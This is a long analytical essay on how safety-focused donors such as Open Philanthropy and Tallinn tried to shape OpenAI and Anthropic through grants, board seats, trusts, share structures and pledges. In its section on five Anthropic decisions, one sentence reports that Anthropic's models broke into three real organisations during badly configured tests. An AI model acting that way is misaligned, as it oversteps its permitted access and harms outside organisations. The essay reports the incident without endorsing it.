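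OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger arrangement. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), it would give $10 million a year for three years, to spend as OpenAI wished. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy expected more of the benefit to come from this partnership than from OpenAI's use of the money.

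Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI might transform the world within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it hard to plan ten years ahead, and thought close contact with a leading laboratory would prepare it for more situations than any single line of research. OpenAI has since become very important, which increases both the grant's possible benefit and its possible harm. In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether its money and support might speed OpenAI up. It did say that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret, but that by 2017 it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement.

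Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had unusually close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, which alerted readers to the conflict of interest but didn't make its judgement more independent. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two best candidates for such a partnership, largely on the advice of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI.

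The arrangement drew criticism at once. Hoffman (2017), a blogger and not the investor who backed DeepMind's founders, calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, namely a respected funder's public support for its claim to be a safety project.

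The money probably mattered more than this argument implies. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was roughly $32 million. A $10 million instalment would have covered nearly a third of that. This makes it less likely that OpenAI mainly wanted an endorsement, but it also strengthens the complaint that a safety donor helped finance a new competitor in the AI race.

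OpenAI may have given up very little by granting the seat. A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* recalled that Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, was keen to have Open Philanthropy on board but wouldn't have minded a refusal, and didn't treat the seat as a concession he had to make to get the money. Young organisations often give board seats to large funders. A funder with a single vote on a friendly board poses little threat to the founders' plans, so they can offer the seat freely.

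### Karnofsky's years on the board

Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021. During his term, in 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company to raise capital. OpenAI capped investors' returns and left the charity's board in control, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Karnofsky later described the seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. The 2019 decision fits that description because it determined what powers the charity would have when the company became valuable.

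Outsiders can't tell how much he influenced the result. The founders had called for a charity before he arrived, and they might have kept the charity in control without him. He might also have talked them out of something worse, which would leave no public trace. A participant in the *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* discussion said that it is generally hard to tell what difference a director made, and that the law might limit what anyone could disclose. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of evidence, but it also means that a donor who buys a board seat may never be able to show other donors whether it was worth the money.

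The Amodei siblings left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky had by then married Daniela Amodei, so he had a close family tie to a competitor of the company he was supposed to oversee. The personal relationships that had made the partnership easier to set up now made it hard for him to stay on OpenAI's board.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, by then its chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

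Toner and McCauley had ties to safety donors. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then helped run a Georgetown University think tank that started with $55 million of its money. McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, another Open Philanthropy grantee. D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, had a business connection to Moskovitz instead, as a board member of his software company, Asana. None of the three represented a donor. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant had ended, and the directors' legal duty was to OpenAI's mission.

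The four had the formal power to remove Altman, because the charity controlled the company, a majority of the charity's directors could dismiss the chief executive, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Yet within five days they agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

OpenAI depended on its researchers and Microsoft's computing power, and the board controlled neither. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

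The directors could reinstate Altman and keep OpenAI under the charity's control, or they could refuse and be left with a charity that had hardly any staff, while its former employees built the same models at Microsoft with no charity overseeing them. A director who cares mainly about safety has good reason to prefer the first outcome, so the employees' threat was effective even against directors who owned no shares and had nothing to gain from a sale.

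The directors also weakened their own position, as they never gave the staff a detailed explanation and Sutskever changed sides after three days. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether a board could stop the release of a dangerous model. Staff might be less willing to follow a chief executive who had just ignored a specific danger, but they would still have shares to sell, and a competitor could still offer them jobs.

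DeepMind's founders and many of its researchers wanted independence, but Google owned the company. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority that DeepMind's founders lacked, but not the loyalty of the staff. A board probably needs both to change a frontier company's course against its management's wishes, as well as enough money to keep the company running while it looks for new investors.

### The 2025 restructuring

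In December 2024, OpenAI proposed giving its for-profit company a more ordinary structure, which would have ended the charity's control. But charities can't dispose of their assets freely. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities for the public. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control.

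The two attorneys general approved a revised plan in October 2025. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. It received 26 percent of the shares, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, so the Foundation is far wealthier than Good Ventures, but nearly all its wealth is in shares of the company it is supposed to oversee.

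The attorneys general attached conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company.
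- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

These terms are much stronger than Google's promise to DeepMind, because public officials know the terms and can go to court to enforce them. But they are weaker in practice than they look. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. The conditions also don't solve the problem of November 2023, because the Foundation can replace every director of the company but can't stop the staff from leaving in response. The safety committee's power may be easier to use, since employees have less reason to resign over a delay to one model than over the loss of their chief executive.

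### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had turned a charity he had paid for into a business for their own benefit. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring and order repayment of up to $134 billion, although The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* puts the sum at $150 billion. By then he also had a competing AI company.

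OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions and had himself proposed a for-profit structure, provided he kept control (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). They also presented evidence that he had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI would probably need a for-profit arm to attract large investors (SFist, *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case*, 2026).

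On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed him three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment. He said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury didn't accept this. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, including one against Microsoft. SFist reported that a question about antitrust law remained open.

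The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if he had sued in time, he might not have won what he wanted. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo what the attorneys general had negotiated. When Musk asked her before the trial to halt the conversion, she called such an order "extraordinary and rarely granted".

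The time limits make it hard for donors to decide when to sue. A charity's purpose usually changes in small steps, so a donor who sues after the first one has little evidence of harm, while a donor who waits until the change is obvious may find that the time limit started running years earlier. Donors could reduce this problem by writing exact conditions into the gift, such as repayment if the charity gives up control of its company. Open Philanthropy made its grant for general support and relied on Karnofsky's presence on the board to protect its aims.

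### Was it worth it?

Defenders of the OpenAI grant can cite benefits that did not depend on winning board votes. Open Philanthropy expected to learn more about AI research, meet leading researchers and make safety a more respectable subject for them to work on. Weekly visits to OpenAI, one of the two laboratories it considered most important, could well have achieved the first two. Open Philanthropy later spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the field, so even a modest improvement in its judgement might justify the $30 million grant.

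Defenders can also argue that OpenAI's legal mission proved useful. Without it, two attorneys general would have had no power to insist that a charity keep control of a company then worth about $500 billion. But the founders chose that mission in 2015, more than a year before Karnofsky joined the board. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for it only if he helped preserve it in 2019, and nobody has shown that he did.

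Critics say that safety donors gave OpenAI money and respectability when it was small, and that OpenAI then sped up the race the donors feared. Karnofsky has acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has made the world worse. The effect of the respectability is harder to measure than that of the money, but it may have reassured worried researchers about joining OpenAI, as Tallinn's investment may have done at Anthropic. The $30 million was a large share of OpenAI's budget in 2017 but small compared with Microsoft's first $1 billion two years later. If the money sped up the race, it must have done so mostly by helping OpenAI reach the point where Microsoft wanted to invest.

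OpenAI took up alignment research, one of the three things Karnofsky had planned to argue for, but its commitment didn't last. In July 2023 it promised a new alignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. If a company's computing power grows 4.2-fold each year, as the amount used to train leading models has, 20 percent of its 2023 total is less than 0.1 percent of its 2027 total. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. Tallinn complained to Semafor in 2023 that the leaders of the laboratories he had funded were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the danger.

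Two companies are too few to show how often board seats give donors lasting influence over safety. If seats worked half the time, independently at each company, there would still be a 25 percent chance of both failing. Two failures would only make it hard to believe that seats work more than about 78 percent of the time, since the chance of both failing would then be below 5 percent. It also isn't certain that Karnofsky's seat was a failure.

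The way donors chose companies also makes their influence hard to measure. Open Philanthropy picked OpenAI partly because its leaders seemed "highly value-aligned", and Tallinn invested in DeepMind after he became worried about AI. When such a company hires safety researchers or accepts unusual limits on its owners, the donor may have caused it, or the founders may have wanted it all along. Comparing OpenAI with a company that had no safety donors, such as Meta, wouldn't separate the two explanations, because the founders' views would differ too.

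A dated record of specific decisions, showing what managers first proposed and what a director changed, would be much better evidence. Open Philanthropy planned something similar, with an informal review of the partnership each year and a more thorough one after three years. The first question was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The grant page lists the review questions but doesn't report any findings.

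## What did safety-minded investors obtain at Anthropic?

Safety-minded donors started from a stronger position at Anthropic than at DeepMind or OpenAI. They led its first large funding round, and the director Tallinn had argued for sat on a board that had only four members in 2023. They also made a very large profit. Evidence that they changed any of Anthropic's decisions is much harder to find.

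### The first two funding rounds

Anthropic raised its $124 million Series A in May 2021 at a valuation of $623 million, according to Äripäev. The investors together got about a fifth of the company if that valuation included the new money, or about a sixth if it didn't. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, the investor James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic. All of these except McClave appear in the field's list of large funders, either themselves or through their foundations. One critic of the deal wrote that Holden Karnofsky, who has close family ties to two of Anthropic's founders, had advised Moskovitz to invest.

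Sam Bankman-Fried did not invest in this round, though people often list him among its investors. Tallinn has pointed out that FTX bought its $500 million of non-voting shares later, when the company was already well under way. FTX bought them in the $580 million Series B of 2022, which Bankman-Fried led and in which Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, dates FTX's investment to 2021, which is probably the same mistake.

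When donors invested matters for judging what they got. The Series A investors could elect a director, and they invested while the founders were still deciding how to run the company. FTX later invested four times as much as the whole Series A but got no vote.

Augment reports that in 2024 the people winding up FTX sold a roughly 8 percent stake in Anthropic to institutional buyers for $884 million, though there may have been further sales. The sale ended any chance that the gains would pay for AI safety grants. By the time Anthropic went public, each 1 percent of the company was worth about $15 billion.

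### A director whom Tallinn trusted

Tallinn had proposed Luke Muehlhauser for a seat instead of taking one himself. He told Semafor that he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser had once run MIRI and was making AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz, another Series A investor, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

In July 2023 Vox listed Muehlhauser as the director for the Series A shareholders. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who represented the ordinary shareholders; and Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist who had led the Series C. A quarter of the board's votes is a lot for investors who own less than a fifth of a company. But the two founders, the Amodeis, had half the votes, so Muehlhauser could not have outvoted them even with Razavi's support.

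The seat was also temporary. Anthropic planned for a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to take over the right to fill it after certain dates had passed and the company had raised certain sums. By May 2026 Muehlhauser was no longer on the board.

The Series A investors lost a representative of their own, but they may have got a longer-lasting safeguard. A director elected by shareholders answers to whoever owns the shares. Those owners can change, as they did when FTX collapsed, whereas nobody can buy the Trust's votes in the same way.

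### How the Trust works

The Trust holds Class T stock, which pays no dividends and which it can't sell. The stock lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, which meant three of five in the original plan and means four of seven on the present board. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to choose directors willing to do so.

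Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its managers and investors, and they own no shares in the company. Vox reported that their pay would be "modest". Three years later, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Weinberg and Pau (2026) put it at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. A trustee who earned that much would have something to lose by annoying the company, though far less than someone with shares. Trustees often attend board meetings and give advice on policy and safety.

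The trustees choose their own successors. According to Vox, Anthropic's executives can't veto a choice, but CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* says the trustees consult the company first.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees together with some board observers. This is probably the closest link between the early investors and the Trust, since Muehlhauser was a director when Anthropic announced the names, and Tallinn's money had helped put him there. The five were:

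- Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American government
- Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl, the head of Evidence Action, a global development charity
- Zach Robinson, the interim head of Effective Ventures, a foundation that supports effective altruist projects

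Vox noted that many of the trustees on the list came from the effective altruism movement. A donor from that movement could have expected them to share many of his concerns, although they had no obligation to him.

### The trustees and directors in 2026

Of the five, only Shah is still a trustee. Christiano and Matheny, the two with the most experience of AI risk, left first. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, joined. Cuéllar left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move makes the trustees look less independent of the company's managers than they are meant to be, though there is no evidence that he was lenient toward the company as a trustee.

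By October 2026 the trustees were Shah, who chairs the Trust, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, leaving a fifth seat empty. Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, thought the membership covered foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well but was weaker on the danger of losing control of AI. He added that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI that warns of this danger.

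The Trust has mainly appointed business leaders to the board, including Jay Kreps, a software executive; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority.

Kingston had trouble identifying the four directors who made up the Trust's majority. The board then had seven members, and Anthropic had publicly attributed only three appointments to the Trust. The fourth could have been Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official who had joined in February, but Kingston came to think it was more likely Daniela Amodei, whose old seat was due to pass to the Trust. If so, the Trust's majority depended on counting Anthropic's own president. That majority ended when Kreps resigned in May, which by Kingston's count left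 three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders.

### Formal power and practical control

One Anthropic employee, who joined in 2021, has defended the Trust as meaningful oversight. Nobody can take away its right to elect a majority of the board without its consent, except through amendments that are very difficult to pass. Anthropic consults the trustees before it changes its safety policy, and sends them reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before releasing it. On this view, the Trust should step in if the company abandons its mission and otherwise let the managers run the company. The employee keeps a private list of reasons to resign, which includes the abolition of the Trust without a good replacement.

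A critic in the same online discussion accepted that the Trust had all of these formal powers but doubted that they mattered much. The critic thought Anthropic's leaders probably had about as much influence over the appointments in practice as the trustees did. The critic also objected that the new directors knew too little about AI risk, served only part-time and had arrived long after they were supposed to, and that the Trust had left some of its own seats empty. The critic blamed the trustees for much of this and thought they should treat governing Anthropic as a full-time job. But the critic still considered Anthropic the best-governed company trying to build human-level AI, because of its executives rather than the Trust.

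The two disagree mostly about whether an unused power is worth anything. It can be, if managers behave better because they know the trustees could replace the board. That requires managers and investors to believe that the trustees might do it. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Time magazine reported that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, had been telling investors that the same couldn't happen at Anthropic. According to the article, directors chosen by the Trust would have much the same incentives as the rest of the board. The employee called the article materially wrong. The critic suspected that Anthropic had wanted to reassure its investors, and argued that doing so weakened the Trust whether or not the article was accurate.

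The share register partly supports the article. Trustees may not own Anthropic shares, but the directors they appoint may. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Hastings holds 9,410 restricted stock units, shares that a company promises to hand over later. At the IPO price they were worth about $780,000, a small sum for a billionaire. A donor-advised fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. That money already belongs to charity, so he wouldn't profit personally, but he could give away more if the shares rose.

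An outsider can't settle the dispute, since the employee relies partly on information that isn't public. So far, though, the public evidence supports the critic. A Trust that intended to challenge the managers on AI risk would probably have appointed at least one specialist in the subject to the board in three years.

### Five decisions

Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier than it did, but waited to deal with safety concerns. This is the best example of restraint from the company's early years, and it happened when the donors' influence should have been greatest. But Tallinn credited Anthropic with the decision and claimed no credit for himself or Muehlhauser, even though he was explaining why he had invested. Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI partly because they thought it wasn't focused enough on safety, so they might well have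 waited without any encouragement.

Anthropic refused to sign the 2023 letter in which Tallinn's Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said the company never signs petitions, and the company told Semafor only that the debate was helpful. This is the clearest of the five tests, because Tallinn had led Anthropic's Series A and everyone knew what he wanted. It was also a demanding one, because a company that signed would have had to stop training its next model, or explain why it hadn't, while its competitors carried on.

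Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company must have before it develops or releases more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". The argument for the change is that a company that pauses when its rivals are level with it may only hand them the lead. But leads in this industry are short, so Anthropic may never have to pause under the new rule.

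According to the employee's description of the procedure, Anthropic was supposed to consult the trustees about this change and needed the board's approval. It is unclear what the trustees advised, or whether Tallinn or Moskovitz objected. Anthropic says the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board only seven weeks later, so they couldn't have outvoted the other directors. The old pledge was the kind of commitment a safety-minded investor would most want to protect, but the investors no longer had a director of their own to defend it, and the Trust either agreed to the change or didn't prevent it.

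Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer of 2026. On 31 August it announced that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In these environments a model learns by trial and error and gets rewards for success. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Such an accident gives managers a strong reason to pause, whoever owns the shares. The trustees may also have pressed for the pause, but nothing about the timing suggests that they had to.

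On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that came much closer to what Tallinn had wanted in 2023. It called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to do only the first of these on its own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz found that the filing also made any slowdown by Anthropic conditional on the rest of the industry slowing down. Anthropic also told investors in the filing that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI.

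Years of argument from people like Tallinn may have helped persuade Amodei, but so may the accidents or the progress of Anthropic's own models. Private influence usually leaves no trace, so investors may have influenced these five decisions without getting public credit. Without that credit, though, a donor considering a similar investment can't point to any of the decisions as something the money bought.

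### "Plan A failed"

As early as 2023, Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed." He considered Anthropic the most careful laboratory, but said that even it was working with something dangerous, and added, "I'm not sure if anyone should be." He believed that even conscientious companies could no longer keep AI under control, and that governments should limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

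Two years later he sounded less regretful. He told critics that declining to invest would not obviously have made the world better, and that the difference might still become apparent.

These two statements are compatible. In the first, he says that his investments did not steer AI development towards safety as he had hoped. In the second, he says that staying out would not have helped much either, which follows almost directly from his belief that other investors would have supplied the money. If that belief is wrong, his investment helped to create one of the leading companies in a race he wanted to slow down, and his second judgement is too generous. The belief is also convenient for someone whose shares had multiplied in value, although he already owned them when he made the harsher judgement.

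### How far the early investors were diluted

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It sold shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and raised more than $100 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, according to CzechCrunch, and later fell with the rest of the market.

Tallinn's exact stake is not public (Mint, *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*), and estimates differ by billions of euros (Äripäev, *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi*, 2026). Even if all of his roughly $60 million had gone into the Series A, it would have bought him at most about 10 percent of the company. If Forbes' estimate of 1.15 percent is right, later rounds reduced his share to roughly an eighth of its original size, or a little more. Anthropic's valuation rose about 2,400-fold between the Series A and the flotation, while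 his money grew about 260-fold. Most of the difference is due to dilution, and some to the higher price he paid in the Series B.

The founders were diluted as well, and each kept about 238 million shares after the offering. If Forbes' estimate of $15.6 billion is right, Tallinn has about 188 million, nearly four fifths as many as each founder. Unlike the early investors, though, the founders arranged to keep control regardless of how many shares they owned. Weinberg and Pau reported in August that the founders' small stakes were one reason for giving them extra votes.

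A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved his stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Amazon and Google each hold more than 5 percent of Anthropic, but in shares without general voting rights. Large commercial investors therefore have no more formal say than the donors, which may reassure donors who worried about the profit motive.

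### What the flotation did to the Trust

Anthropic now has five kinds of shares, which separate voting power from ownership almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
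| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |

The Trust kept its main right after the flotation. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains that issuing more shares doesn't reduce the voting power of the Trust or the founders. A hostile buyer could therefore acquire every Class A share on the market and still be unable to replace the board. Anthropic has also warned shareholders that it may give up profitable opportunities for the sake of its public mission, which will make it harder for people who bought shares after reading the warning to complain if it does.

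But the founders gained more from the new structure than the Trust did. They decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, which covers the election of all the directors the Trust doesn't choose. Each founder also has about 1.6 percent of the general vote through ordinary shares, which brings the seven to about 61 percent if they vote together. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the Trust is protected from Wall Street but not from the people who run the company, whom a safety-minded investor would want it to restrain.

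The Trust's power over the board incidentally helps insiders too, because it makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, and such companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan, as chief executive of a drug company, knows a good deal about testing dangerous products before selling them, but neither man is a specialist in AI.

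Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the flotation to put increasing pressure on these arrangements. Some of that pressure will come from the staff. OpenAI's employees, many of whom were about to sell shares, defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and many can't sell most of their shares until the spring of 2027. If directors chosen by the Trust removed Dario Amodei or stopped an important model before then, those shares could lose value before the employees were able to sell them. The Trust has no more control over whether employees stay than OpenAI's directors had.

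The founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left. The directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, which makes it harder for shareholders to change the board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he thinks this will happen well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to be advancing faster than people can follow. Until the special share disappears, the company's safety will depend mainly on the judgement of the seven people whom Tallinn and the other donors backed in 2021.

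## How much of the money for AI safety now comes from AI companies?

AI companies and their owners account for between 8 and 79 percent of the money donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The low figure counts only grants the OpenAI Foundation has described. The high figure counts everything from donors who have owned shares in a frontier company, including Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook. Far larger sums may follow, because Anthropic, its founders and its employees have promised good causes shares worth about $250 billion at the flotation price, but nobody has publicly reserved any of it for AI safety.

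A donor's promise starts as a pledge, which may be only a public statement. It becomes a commitment when the donor approves a particular grant or puts shares into a body set up to give them away. The money counts as paid only when the recipient has it. Companies tend to say "commit" for any of these stages, which makes their totals hard to compare.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore 2026) reported the pledge in January, when Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion. That made the pledge worth about $21 billion. The founders' shares then rose in value, and by the time Anthropic went public in November, the same pledge was worth $112 billion, according to the Associated Press report carried by KSL.

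The value can also fall. Within a week the shares were trading below the flotation price of $83, the Swedish business site Dagens PS reported in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. At $70, the bottom of the range Anthropic first proposed, the pledge would be worth about $94 billion. The pledges are also voluntary, and the founders can revoke them, according to the same article.

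Other billionaires' record on such promises gives some reason for caution. Many technology executives have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give most of their wealth to charity, but Fore notes that critics complain most signers have yet to follow through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors did.

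It is even less certain how much of the founders' money will go to AI safety. Dario Amodei presented the pledge as a response to inequality, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". That suggests the money will go to poor households or displaced workers at least as much as to alignment research. The first gift to attract attention is consistent with this. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Still, the founders built their company around the dangers of AI, so it would be surprising if AI safety got nothing.

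### Employees' gifts and the company's match

Anthropic's employees can also pledge shares to charities of their choice. The company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee gives, and one for each one a newer employee gives. If a longer-serving employee gives 1,000 shares worth $83 each, charity receives $332,000 in shares, including $83,000 from the employee. About half the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

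Anthropic told investors it had reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations under pledges made before 30 September 2026. According to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach $53 billion. Those estimates imply an average company match of 2.3 to one, which would mean that about two thirds of the pledged shares come from people entitled to the higher matching rate.

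Anthropic's $53 billion match is a firmer promise than its employees' $23 billion, but the company owes the match only if the employees give. If a long-serving employee backs out, charity loses four dollars for every dollar the employee keeps.

Charities will have to wait for most of this money because many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds, where they may stay for years. So even if billions are reported as donated in 2027, very little may have reached working charities by then.

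TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety and to organisations linked to effective altruism. There is a little evidence against this. Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times, reports that just over 60 current and former employees have promised at least 10 percent of their income through Giving What We Can, the movement's best-known pledge. These donors are a small minority of the staff, but they could still own a large part of the pledged shares if many of them joined early.

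Charities in other fields are also preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out how it could grow quickly, and the head of Wild Animal Initiative has met a couple of Anthropic employees. If a tenth of the $76 billion from employees and the match went to AI safety over ten years, the field would gain $760 million a year, about two fifths of what it expects in 2026. At one percent, the field would gain $76 million a year, less than Astralis expects to give in 2026. Outsiders have no good way to choose between these figures yet.

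OpenAI's staff have had fewer chances to give. The company let current and former employees donate vested shares in November 2025, about 18 months later than planned, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). It also held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022. Some early employees own enough shares to give millions of dollars, but there is no public record of how much they gave in total or to whom.

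### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic (The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*). The plan needed shareholders' approval (Sultan and Shah, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*). After Anthropic went public, the fund held nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share.

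The fund can also grow faster than the company. Each time Anthropic's value rises by another 50 percent over the flotation price of $83 a share, the board can choose to add a further 2 percent of the company's shares to the fund. At $83, the fund's original shares are worth about $71 billion. If the price reached the first threshold, $124.50, and the board added the shares, the fund would own 7 percent of the company and its value would more than double, to about $148 billion. Public descriptions don't make clear whether the next threshold would be $166 or $186.75.

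A company can redirect a fund it owns much more easily than it can redirect a charity. The attorneys general who intervened at OpenAI supervise charities but not ordinary subsidiaries. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how it will govern the fund, and binding rules could make it hard for the company to take back the shares. Until then, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word.

Whoever controls Anthropic therefore controls the fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, which decides whether to add shares, and the founders direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. Mowshowitz found in the company's filing that the fund will hold Class N shares, which carry no vote until someone sells them, so the fund gives the founders no extra votes.

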